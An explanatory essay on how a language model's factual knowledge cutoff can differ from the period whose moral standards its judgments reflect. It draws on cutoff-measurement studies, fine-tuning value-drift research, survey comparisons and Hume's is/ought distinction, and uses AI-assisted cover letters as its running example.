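# Knowledge cutoff and value cutoff in language models

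## The difference between missing facts and outdated values

A large language model learns to produce text from a large body of writing collected up to some date, called its knowledge cutoff. The training data contains little or nothing about the world after that date. Moral standards also change, so a model's answers to moral questions may follow standards that most people, or most experts, have since dropped. Missing facts and outdated values can look identical to someone who sees only the model's answers, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

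Suppose a model is asked whether it is dishonest to send a job application letter written with AI help and not say so, and it answers that it plainly is, because an employer reads a cover letter as the applicant's own writing. That was a reasonable answer in 2022. A model with a 2022 cutoff might still give it in late 2026 because its training data doesn't show how much has changed since. Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* put the share of US employees who used AI in their job at least a few times a year at 21% in 2023, when Gallup first measured it. By August 2026 the share was 53%, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 32% used it at least a few times a week. Those figures cover work and not job hunting, but in a December 2025 SurveyMonkey poll, 61% of Americans said they would use AI somewhere in a job application, and 30% said they would have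 it generate a cover letter.

Or the model might have all of these figures and repeat them on request, but still answer as if a person has to write a cover letter alone. More news about AI use wouldn't change that answer, because the answer doesn't depend on how common AI use is.

### Where a model's facts and judgments come from

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. It picks up both facts and attitudes from them. A collection that ends in 2022, for example, contains that year's news and the way people writing then argued about honesty, work and cheating. The pretrained model is good at continuing documents but not much use as an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests paired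 with answers and learns to respond in the same manner. In preference optimization, it trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the better one.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracked several Llama and Qwen models through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. It found that supervised fine-tuning largely sets the positions a model takes on contested questions, and that preference optimization with the usual datasets rarely changes them much. The study did not examine pretraining. A model's verdict on the cover letter may therefore depend a good deal on a file of example answers, which has its own date. Factual knowledge doesn't have a single cutoff either, since a model's knowledge of a given subject often stops earlier than the stated date.

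Once training ends, the model's internal settings stay fixed, but new information can still reach it through the prompt, the text it receives when someone uses it. The prompt includes the user's question, any instructions from the company running the service, and any accompanying documents. Anyone could supply the missing fact by pasting Gallup's figures above the question about the letter. A search tool automates part of this by fetching web pages and adding their text to the prompt.

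Researchers can check how outdated a model's knowledge of simple facts is by comparing its answers to a timeline, but no such timeline exists for a value such as honesty. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a timeline of who held a position when to determine whether each answer names the current holder, a past holder or nobody on the timeline. In one example, it checks a Llama 2 chat model, whose training data ends in September 2022, against the world as of April 2026.

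### Stance, value, framing and value cutoff

Many questions about moral topics don't ask for a moral judgment. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), which puts survey questions to models trained on old text, had to exclude these. Whether smoking causes lung cancer is a question of factual belief, so a change in the answers over the decades reflects epidemiology rather than morality. Whether someone went to church last week asks for a report of behaviour, and whether government lotteries would produce "an unwholesome gambling spirit" asks for a prediction. In the cover letter example, an answer to "Is it dishonest to keep quiet about using AI?" is evidence about a model's values, but answers to "How many applicants use AI for this?" and "Will employers stop reading cover letters?" are not.

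A model's stance is the position it takes in answer to one such question, either support, oppose or neutral. A value is the weight the model gives to some consideration, such as not misleading a reader, and researchers have to infer it from stances across many questions. Bhatia and colleagues did this with 550 questions on 11 topics. They sampled five answers to each question, had another model (GPT-4o) rate how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, and averaged the ratings. If a model's answers on immigration average 60% support, 30% neutral and 10% oppose, they call those three numbers its value on immigration. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the ratings by hand and reported 92% agreement.

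This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word, because the average shows a model's position on a topic but not the reasons for it. Two models could both lean toward telling the employer about the AI, one out of concern for the employer and the other out of concern for rival applicants who wrote their letters unaided. Telling the models apart would take questions on which the two concerns lead to different answers, such as one about a job with only one applicant.

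Framing comes before weighing. It covers which considerations an answer treats as relevant and how it describes the case. For example, calling the AI's contribution "ghostwriting" or "editing" partly decides the verdict in advance.

The value cutoff is the period whose standards a model's value judgments reflect. This is a working label, not an established term, and the parallel with the knowledge cutoff is loose. Text collected in 2022 cannot describe the events of 2025, but any collection includes plenty of writing that expresses the standards of 1990. A value cutoff is therefore a rough period at best, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same for every topic.

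A model's values are also easy to confuse with its knowledge of other people's values. *ChronoCulture* (2026) tested how well six models could represent a country's survey answers in different years. The models often got one period about right but gave much the same answers for other years. Where attitudes had shifted strongly, they captured the direction of the change better than its size, and naming the year in the question didn't reliably help. This is a gap in factual knowledge about people's values. A model could score perfectly on this test and still apply the standard of 2022 when someone asks it directly about the cover letter.

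### "Value lock"

Concern about outdated values in language models predates today's assistants. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) warned of "value-lock", in which technology that relies on language models keeps "older, less-inclusive understandings" in place while society moves on. The paper argued that much of what social movements do is get people to describe familiar events in new terms. For example, as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's coverage of shootings of Black people increased, articles appeared sooner after the events, and editors wrote or updated articles about earlier shootings.

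Those earlier shootings were already known, but editors had come to see them as parts of one story. A model trained on text from before that change in framing could have every name and date right and still describe each shooting as an isolated incident.

Bender and colleagues doubted that retraining would solve the problem. They thought full retraining was then too expensive for even large companies to keep pace with this sort of change. Fine-tuning might work, but someone would have to find text that captures the new framing and a way to check that the model had learned it. They also argued that the data may never properly represent a movement that the press ignores or distorts, so recent data doesn't guarantee recent values. They didn't test these arguments with measurements. Their wording implies that the newer understanding is the better one, which may well be true of their example, but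 a newer understanding isn't always better.

Some later work treats the two kinds of staleness as one again. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), a catalogue of the ways AI systems go wrong, puts outdated information (former officeholders, old prices) and "obsolete social attitudes" under a single entry, "temporal bias". It attributes both to missing data: the world has changed, and neither the training data nor the model contains the change. This explanation fits the catalogue's example of a financial chatbot trained in 2020 that recommends Zoom and Peloton shares in 2025. It fits obsolete attitudes less well, because the model already has them and adding newer text does not necessarily remove them.

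*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) raises a similar problem in law. It examines whether models can stand in for the "reasonable person", the imagined ordinary citizen whose judgment courts use as a standard in negligence cases and elsewhere. It describes a "democratic lag", in which models reflect past majorities rather than present ones, and asks whether a court in 2025 should rely on a model trained before #MeToo or the pandemic. It proposes, in part, labeling each model with its knowledge cutoff so that users can allow for later cultural shifts. The label helps only to the extent that the model's values date from the same time as its facts.

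### Four combinations

If facts and values can each be current or outdated, there are four cases. In the cover letter example, suppose the older standard requires the applicant to write the letter unaided, and the newer one allows any help that doesn't mislead the employer about the applicant.

A similar shift took place at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn* (Burleigh, 2025) reported that the company had barred applicants from using AI, saying it wanted to see their "personal interest" and their communication skills without AI. Within months it reversed the rule. In *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), Anthropic asks applicants to write a first draft themselves and then use Claude to refine it, and forbids using Claude to make up experience. It also tells applicants to be transparent,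 but doesn't specify whether they should disclose their use of AI in the letter.

| Facts | Values | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Current | Many applicants now use AI on their letters and employers are aware of it. If the experience is really yours and the employer has no rule against it, leaving the AI out isn't dishonest. |
| Current | Outdated | Many applicants now use AI on their letters, but a cover letter should be your own writing. Sending one that isn't, without saying so, is dishonest however many people do it. |
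| Outdated | Current | Help is fine as long as the employer isn't misled. But hardly anyone uses a program for this, so the employer will assume that the phrasing shows how well you write. Mention it. |
| Outdated | Outdated | A cover letter should be your own writing, and employers have no reason to suspect otherwise. Keeping quiet about the program is dishonest. |

Three of the four answers favour disclosure, so the verdict alone can't identify the problem. The answer with outdated facts and current values applies the newer standard correctly, since in the world of 2022 that standard does favour telling the employer. If that model is given Gallup's figures, its advice should change. If the model that is outdated on both counts is given the same figures, its answer should become the one in the second row of the table, which has a better-informed argument for the same verdict. An observer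 who looked only at the verdict would conclude that the new figures had no effect.

### Three yardsticks for "outdated"

An outdated value matches an earlier standard but not the current one. It may still be correct. This definition doesn't specify the current standard, for which there are at least three candidates.

Public opinion is the easiest to measure. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared models with the World Values Survey, which has run in seven waves since 1981. On 75 questions common to the last three waves, the models' answers were closest to contemporary opinion. This is only weak evidence against value lock, because each model had to state what percentage falls on each answer option, which is arguably closer to estimating what people think than to giving its own judgment. Contemporary opinion also varies by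 country. In the latest wave, DeepSeek-R1, one of the models, matched the United States and Chile much better than Egypt and Myanmar.

Even within one study, people disagree about whether writers should disclose AI help with a text like a cover letter. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 people short scenarios about AI-assisted writing, some of them about texts that, like cover letters, readers use to evaluate the writer. Participants in the reader's position thought disclosure more necessary than those in the writer's position. Their answers also depended on how much AI text went straight into the final version and how replaceable the AI's contribution was, but the purpose of the text had no main effect. A model that tells applicants to disclose would be closer to the readers' view than the writers', and it's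 hard to say which group is "the public".

Expert guidance is a more precise standard where a recognised body publishes dated rules, but cover letters have no such body. The closest substitute is an employer's own policy, which governs that employer's applications and little else. Anthropic's policy also comes from a company that sells the tool in question, and Burleigh suggests that getting candidates to use the product may have been one of the motives. Guidance can also change quickly, and a model trained between the ban and its reversal would have learned a rule that was obsolete within months.

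The remaining candidate is the best-supported view, meaning the one with the strongest reasons and evidence, whoever holds it. Identifying that view requires moral reasoning. If an undisclosed AI-written cover letter is wrong because it gives the employer a false belief, then it matters what employers now infer from a good letter. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) reports evidence from Freelancer.com, a freelance marketplace that gave some of its workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. After the tool was introduced, the correlation between how closely a letter fitted the job post and whether the worker got a callback fell by 52%. The fall was immediate and larger among experienced employers, and employers turned instead to workers' past jobs on the platform. Employers seem to have stopped treating a well-tailored letter as a sign of ability. If so, an undisclosed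 AI-written letter deceives them less than it used to.

The study covers only one platform, and it measures what employers did, not what they thought applicants owed them. An employer might discount every letter and still want applicants to be open about the help. The evidence therefore affects the argument but doesn't settle it. Based on this evidence, a model could reasonably take either side, even if its position were clearly behind or ahead of the opinion polls. Surveys also can't determine whether a model should follow current opinion at all.

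## How a model's knowledge and values come to have different dates

Developers usually advertise a single knowledge cutoff for each model. But pretraining text comes from many years, and post-training material has its own dates. A model's knowledge of a subject can therefore stop years before the advertised cutoff, and its values can date from an earlier or later time than its knowledge.

### Effective cutoffs

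In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguish a model's reported cutoff, the date its developer gives, from its effective cutoff for a particular resource, such as Wikipedia or the tax code. The effective cutoff is the date of the version of that resource the model matches most closely. In their example, someone takes tax advice from a model with a reported cutoff of 2023, unaware that its knowledge of the tax code dates from 2022.

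Wikipedia suits this kind of measurement because it keeps the past versions of every article. Cheng and colleagues took about 5,000 of the most edited articles and collected each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well various models predicted the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each version. Their measure is perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

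$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick each token from ten equally likely ones.

For each month, the highest and lowest 2.5% of the scores were dropped and the rest were averaged. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff. Suppose an article gave a town's population as 48,000 in 2019 and 51,000 in 2023. If a model assigns a higher probability to 48,000, its training data probably included the 2019 version more often. A single article is weak evidence, but the estimates were stable with as few as 100 articles. The lowest average is often only slightly below the averages for nearby months, so the result is better read as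 a range of likely dates than as an exact month.

As expected, models trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, best matched the articles from that month. RedPajama's training data includes a March 2023 copy, but the model best matched the articles from mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

Because these datasets are public, Cheng and colleagues could search them for causes, and they found two. One is that web crawls contain old pages. Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, which publishes regular snapshots of the web. A snapshot taken in 2023 contains plenty of old material, including copies of Wikipedia articles as they stood in 2016. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data are versions from before 2023, so older versions outnumber newer ones.

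The other cause is faulty removal of duplicates from training data. Developers' software often misses copies that differ in some trivial way. C4, a cleaned-up web crawl that several models use, was meant to keep only one copy of any three-sentence passage, but Cheng and colleagues found two documents in it that were identical except for their spacing. Falcon's web dataset left out everything from Wikipedia's own site but still included copies of its articles from other sites, and a model trained only on that dataset best matched the Wikipedia of about January 2020.

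Deliberate duplication can also make a model's effective cutoff later. The Pile includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of the Pythia model trained on the Pile without the repeats, the sharp match with March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. Small and large Pythia models had the same effective cutoff, which suggests that the date depends on the data rather than on how much a model can absorb.

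This is hard to confirm for commercial models. In Ai2's article *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Marone says the team tried the same method on some closed models but couldn't verify the findings.

Newer open models show the same gap. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the perplexity test on two models whose training data ends in December 2023, and got May 2019 for Llama 3.1 8B and September 2018 for OLMo 2 7B. The paper counts these differences as errors, averaging 2.71 years over 13 models, because its goal was to predict when the training data ends. Much of that error is the gap Cheng and colleagues had set out to describe.

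### Newer facts that a model has but doesn't use

A model that matches old text most closely might still give up-to-date answers. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, tested models' answers directly, using 20,148 questions built from Wikipedia tables. Each question, which might ask who coaches a particular team, had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They scored each model's answers against the correct answers for every year. Llama 2's answers best matched those for 2019, although its training data ends in September 2022.

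Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 to answer for 2022. They trained it on the questions where its best of ten tries came closest to the 2022 answer, to avoid teaching it entirely new facts. Its score for 2022 rose by up to 62%, even though the questions didn't mention a year. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages than the training questions, so the model is unlikely to have learned the answers during fine-tuning. It must already have learned many of the 2022 answers but favoured older ones. The researchers suggest this may be because recent years take up less of the pretraining text.

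Fine-tuning the model towards an earlier year also worked. Tuning it towards 2010 raised its score for that year to as much as 2.8 times what it had been. So the effective cutoff is partly a default setting. A model that gives an old figure for how many applicants use AI on their cover letters may also have learned the newer figure and need only a slight adjustment to use it.

### Finding the cutoff from a model's answers

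The perplexity test needs the probabilities a model assigns to each token, which many commercial services don't reveal. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses only a model's answers. The researchers collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a DeepSeek model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the news came out. A typical question is what date a particular actor died on. The model under test has to answer briefly or say that it doesn't know.

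A DeepSeek model grades each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matches the correct one. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed closely with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Pęzik and colleagues then sort the grades by date and run an algorithm that looks for sudden drops in the average. The algorithm divides the timeline into segments so that the grades within each segment are as similar as possible. It applies a penalty for each extra division so that small fluctuations don't count as drops.

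Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues also keep an online leaderboard for *LLMLagBench*, with questions up to October 2025. The table compares some of its results with the developers' stated cutoff dates. The last four columns give the average grade for questions about each year.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Detected drops | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | December 2024 | 1.78 | 1.80 | 1.68 | 0.02 |
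| GPT-5 | September 2024 | June and October 2024 | 1.77 | 1.76 | 1.08 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | August 2022, January 2025 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | August 2023 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

Gemini 3 Pro nearly has one clean cutoff, within a month of Google's date. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the drop in grades comes almost a year before the official date. A detected drop isn't always a cutoff, though. Claude Opus 4.5's grades fell only slightly after August 2022, and it still answered questions about 2024 events well.

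Pęzik and colleagues suggest that an early drop may mark the end of one training phase, with a later phase adding patchier knowledge. But in their paper, at least eleven models from nine developers have a first drop between February 19 and 26, 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same week. The questions after that date may be harder, or the web may contain less text about later events. Refusals also make the drops harder to interpret. After its last drop, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the questions, so the test can't show whether it had learned some of the answers. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, declined only 13% and got most of the rest wrong.

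Some developers now publish two cutoff dates for a model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) distinguishes the training data cutoff from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable date is February 2025, but according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* the model was trained on data up to July 2025. For Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026, which *LLMLagBench* cannot check because its questions end in October 2025.

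A stale fact can do harm even when the question doesn't appear to depend on a date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether blood lead levels of 15 micrograms per decilitre in manufacturing workers called for intervention. The model applied US standards with higher thresholds, without noting that they might be out of date. Pęzik and colleagues report that 15 became the European Union's limit in February 2024, after the model's training data ended. The example is ambiguous, because the model may default to US rules over European ones whatever their date. Even so, its advice could reflect a current concern for workers' health and still be too lax.

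Testing a model's cutoff is more reliable than asking the model for it. The leaderboard lists September 2021 as gpt-oss-120b's self-reported cutoff, almost three years before OpenAI's date. Van Adrichem and colleagues studied a closely related question, which year a model treats as the present, and their work helps explain such mistakes. They asked models directly, and also gave them the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 2021 there", to see whether they continued with "was" or "is". The year at which the continuations switch from the past tense to the present or future shows roughly which year the model treats as the present.

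Across 13 pretrained models, the date implied by the tense test was on average within 10 months of the end of the training data. Direct questions were far less reliable before post-training. One pretrained OLMo 2 model's answers varied widely with the wording, but after supervised fine-tuning it always answered 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data. Telling models in the prompt that it was some other year changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases but the tense in only 1.7%. The year a model states and the year its tense implies can thus come from different stages of training, and changing one needn't change the other.

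### How supervised fine-tuning sets a model's stances

To find out when models acquire their stances, Bhatia and colleagues asked models the same 550 questions repeatedly during post-training. The questions come from a collection of prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for chatbots. The researchers removed purely factual prompts and turned statements into questions. One question is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

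They began with four pretrained models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot. Alpaca contains instructions and answers that a language model generated, mostly for everyday tasks.

Two measures describe what happened. The drift magnitude is the change in a model's average probability of taking a given stance. If $v_t(T)_s$ is the average probability of stance $s$ on topic $T$ at point $t$ in training, the drift magnitude between $t$ and a later point $t'$ is

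$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

The drift time measures how quickly the change came. Bhatia and colleagues find the highest or lowest value that the stance reaches during the training stage and count the steps until the model comes within the 95% confidence interval of that value. They divide this by the total number of steps:

$$\eta_s(t,t') = \frac{\text{steps needed to come within that interval}}{\text{total steps in the stage}}$$

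After fine-tuning on WildChat, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model was 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer on immigration. Nearly all of this change took place in the first 9% of training (a drift time of 0.09). After fine-tuning on Alpaca instead, the model was only 1 point more likely to give a neutral answer and 15 points more likely to give a supportive one. The base model and the questions were the same both times, so the difference must come from the fine-tuning data.

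The stances in the datasets fit the same pattern. Among entries on the same topics as their questions, Bhatia and colleagues found that 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. The people who assembled these datasets mostly wanted models to follow instructions better and weren't trying to teach any view on immigration.

Bhatia and colleagues then ran preference optimization on two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with three algorithms (SimPO, PPO and DPO). They call the changes minimal, which slightly understates some of them. On climate change, training on UltraFeedback raised support by 0.27 with SimPO and 0.20 with PPO, but by only 0.01 with DPO. On immigration, the increases were 0.18, 0.11 and 0.02. The effect is usually smaller than WildChat's, but some of these shifts are larger than Alpaca's on immigration.

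They attribute the modest effect to the datasets, where the better and worse answers mostly take the same position and differ in length, tone or style. To test this, they generated a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts and marked the same side as better throughout. With supporting answers marked as better, DPO raised the Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53. With opposing answers marked as better, DPO moved the model only part of the way, because the method works best on answers to which the model already assigns a high probability. SimPO raised support by 0.15. PPO changed almost nothing, probably because it penalizes the model for moving away from its fine-tuned starting point. Preference optimization can therefore change a model's stance if the paired answers contrast clearly, but the result also depends on the algorithm.

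These models are small by current standards, and the study leaves out pretraining, so it can't show how much of a finished assistant's outlook was there before post-training. It also can't show whether the extra 38 points of neutrality on immigration reflect an old view or a new one, because that requires a comparison with the opinions of a particular period.

### Stances inherited from older models

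The date of a fine-tuning dataset matters because of what supervised fine-tuning rewards. For each request $x$ and example answer $y$ in a dataset $D$, training adjusts the model $\pi_\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This quantity gets smaller as the example answers become more probable. The formula does not separate the useful qualities of an answer, such as its clarity, from the position it takes. If an older model wrote the answers, the newer model learns to imitate both its writing style and its opinions.

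Bhatia and colleagues think this is probably what happened with WildChat, whose conversations were with GPT-3.5, a chatbot known for declining to take sides. They didn't test this explanation separately. One way to test it would be to collect answers to the same requests from assistants of different ages and fine-tune a copy of the same base model on each set.

If they are right, fine-tuning on WildChat would leave the 3-billion-parameter Llama model with knowledge from 2023 and the conversational habits of an assistant built on text from 2021. The Llama model has pretraining data up to December 2023, while OpenAI gives September 2021 as the cutoff for GPT-3.5. Those habits needn't reflect what the public thought in 2021, however. A chatbot's reluctance to discuss immigration, for example, probably owes more to its developer's decisions than to its pretraining text.

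Suppose a fine-tuning dataset from 2023 contains an assistant's reply that calls it dishonest not to disclose AI help with a cover letter. Training on that reply makes the model more likely to give the same verdict, even if the base model was trained on three more years of debate on the subject.

Developers still train on the output of other models. Anthropic (2026) lists synthetic data from other models among the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Synthetic data can be anything from mathematics exercises to full conversations, so its use alone doesn't show that the Claude models inherited any stances from other models. They could still have done so, even with a recent pretraining cutoff.

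### Principles that developers write down

Developers also choose values deliberately. Anthropic says the goal of post-training these Claude models is an assistant whose behaviour "aligns with the values described in Claude's constitution", a document that sets out how Claude should act. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which it calls its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

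A developer can revise such a document at any time, with or without new pretraining text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 18, 2026 revision of the Model Spec that added guidance on relationships between teenagers and AI assistants, clarified what to do about false premises and removed some outdated guidance for older models. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces OpenAI's announcements, lists another revision on October 29 that reorganized the document around five values, which include minimizing harm and being honest and transparent.

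Principles like these can be newer than a model's knowledge. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for all four models in its autumn lineup. If a developer trained a model with that cutoff on principles written in October, the model's official values would be four months newer than its knowledge. A model's values can also fall behind the published principles, since a model already in use doesn't change when its developer revises them. The date of a revision doesn't show which models, if any, were trained on the new version.

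Written principles are also too general to settle every case. For example, a commitment to honesty and transparency doesn't determine whether an applicant must mention AI help with a cover letter. The model has to work out what honesty requires, and it may draw on attitudes from its pretraining text or its fine-tuning examples. It could then apply a principle written in 2026 using a 2022 idea of what counts as a lie.

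Standing instructions are quicker to change than a model's knowledge or values, because Anthropic can rewrite them without retraining the model. On Anthropic's website, Claude receives a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's first message. Anthropic tests its models on 1,350 pairs of requests about 150 political topics, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite sides. With no added instructions, Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view 41.4% of the time. On the website, where the system prompt includes an instruction to engage even-handedly, it did so 60.2% of the time. The test measures how a model treats opposing views, which is part of how it frames an issue, but not which side it takes.

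### Comparing models with dated opinion surveys

Measuring the date of a model's values is harder than explaining how it could differ from the date of its knowledge. In the most direct attempt so far, Liu and colleagues compared models with the World Values Survey. On the 75 questions that waves 5 to 7 share, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both came closest to wave 7, the latest.

They define the alignment between model $M$ and country $c$ over a set of questions $Q$ as

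$$A(M,c) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{WD\big(D_M(q), D_c(q)\big)}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

where $D_M(q)$ is the set of percentages that the model states for the answer options, $D_c(q)$ is the country's actual percentages, and $N_q$ is the number of options. $WD$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. Moving 10% of the answers from "agree" to "strongly agree" costs less than moving them to "strongly disagree". A score of 1 means a perfect match.

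On a question with four options, a country's answers might split 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%, while the model's stated split is 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. The running totals differ by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to a distance of 0.4. Dividing that by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives an alignment of about 0.87. GPT-5's average alignment was 0.86 across 66 countries and regions, on a larger set of 144 questions from wave 7.

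Liu and colleagues offer two reasons why the latest wave fits best, but they did not test either. The people who give feedback during fine-tuning live in the present, and the web holds more text from recent years. Results from Bhatia and colleagues cast some doubt on the first reason, at least for ordinary preference data, though present-day writers may also supply examples for supervised fine-tuning.

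This result is imprecise because the waves are long and far apart. The World Values Survey dates wave 5 to 2005–2009, wave 6 to 2010–2014 and wave 7 to 2017–2022. A best match with wave 7 means only that a model's stated opinions are closer to those of 2017–2022 than to those of the two earlier periods. A model with the attitudes of 2018 and a model with the attitudes of 2025 could both match wave 7 best. The *LLMLagBench* leaderboard detects GPT-5's last drop in October 2024, about two years after wave 7 ended, and the survey does not cover opinion in between. Most of the growth in AI use at work also came after wave 7.

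The 75 questions also lean towards older issues, because each had to appear in all three waves. Issues that first became controversial after 2009 are therefore missing. Going back further by adding wave 4 would have made this worse, leaving only 48 questions.

Then there is the choice of countries. Liu and colleagues didn't compare the waves across the whole world. They first worked out how well the average of all countries' answers matches each country, as a benchmark. They then kept only the countries where the model's own alignment was within 0.02 of that benchmark:

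$$\left|A(M,c) - A(\text{average},c)\right| < 0.02$$

They chose 0.02 so that at least five countries would remain. This leaves out most of the countries that the model represents badly, so the trend may not hold for them. It may also bias the comparison toward wave 7, because the alignment scores that led them to filter the countries came from that wave. If the filter itself used those scores, it would tend to select countries that the model happens to match well in wave 7, and the match would be somewhat weaker in any other wave. Repeating the comparison with every country, or with countries chosen by their wave 5 scores, would show how much the choice of countries affects the result.

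### Either date can be the later one

A model's knowledge is newer than its values when, for example, a developer fine-tunes a recent base model on an older assistant's answers. A model's values can also be newer than its knowledge. RedPajama's knowledge matches Wikipedia as of mid-2019, so fine-tuning it on example answers written in 2023 would make its values about four years newer than much of its knowledge. Historical models, which researchers pretrain only on text from before a chosen date, can have a much wider gap if they then receive modern post-training.

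Both gaps can occur in the same model on different topics. An assistant with a June 2026 cutoff might have plenty of current information about the use of AI in job applications but judge the practice by fine-tuning examples from 2023. When asked about lead exposure, the same assistant might rely on a safety limit from 2019 but apply a principle about preventing harm that its developer revised this autumn.

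## When new facts should change a moral judgment

New figures on AI use in hiring should change a model's judgment about the cover letter only if that judgment depends on what employers assume. Philosophers worked out how moral judgments depend on facts long before language models existed, and their answer applies to these models too.

### From "is" to "ought"

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* (1740), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality would start with statements about God or human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then switch without notice to "ought" and "ought not". An "ought" adds something that the earlier statements didn't contain, so Hume wanted these writers to explain how it could follow from them.

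The premise that most employers now expect applicants to use AI does not, by itself, imply anything about whether an applicant may keep quiet about using it. Combined with a second premise, that keeping quiet is wrong only if it misleads the employer, it implies that keeping quiet is usually fine. But the second premise is a moral claim, not a new fact about the world in 2026. A poll could show how many people accept it, but that result would be another descriptive fact and would not by itself show that the premise is right.

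Hume thought that reason can influence conduct when people use it to learn that something they would want or dislike exists, or to learn what causes what. In his example, a man wrongly takes a distant fruit to be delicious, then goes about reaching it in the wrong way. Correcting either mistake would change what he does but not his taste in fruit. Hume thought a person who makes such mistakes is "more to be lamented than blam'd". A model that advises disclosure because its information about employers is still from 2022 is making this kind of mistake.

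A long footnote in the same chapter is even more relevant to the cover letter. In it, Hume answers a writer who held that all wrongdoing comes down to causing false beliefs. Hume replies that, on this theory, a thief who climbs in by a ladder and makes sure nobody notices has done nothing wrong, because nobody ends up believing anything false. Even if the theory were right about which acts are wrong, its defender would still have to explain why falsehood is wrong. Likewise, showing that the employer has a false belief doesn't settle how much that matters or whether anything else is wrong with what the applicant did.

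Hume also drew a much stronger conclusion, that moral distinctions come from feeling and not from reason. He wrote that however closely you examine a wilful murder, you won't find its vice until you turn to your own disapproval. Many philosophers reject this conclusion, but they can still accept the logical point. Even if reason can discover moral truths, an argument from facts to a moral judgment needs one of those truths as a premise.

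### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

Two recruiters arguing about the cover letter might disagree about what employers assume when they read one. Or they might agree about that, but one objects to undisclosed help and the other doesn't. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson called the first kind disagreement in belief and the second disagreement in attitude, and most moral arguments involve both.

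Stevenson thought attitudes play a larger part than beliefs in ethical disagreement. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Chapter Summary* gives two reasons from his essay "The Nature of Ethical Disagreement". People's attitudes determine which beliefs are relevant to the argument, and the argument ends when their attitudes agree, whether or not their beliefs do. Scientific methods can normally settle the factual disagreement, which often helps resolve the rest, but two people may agree on every fact and still have opposing attitudes.

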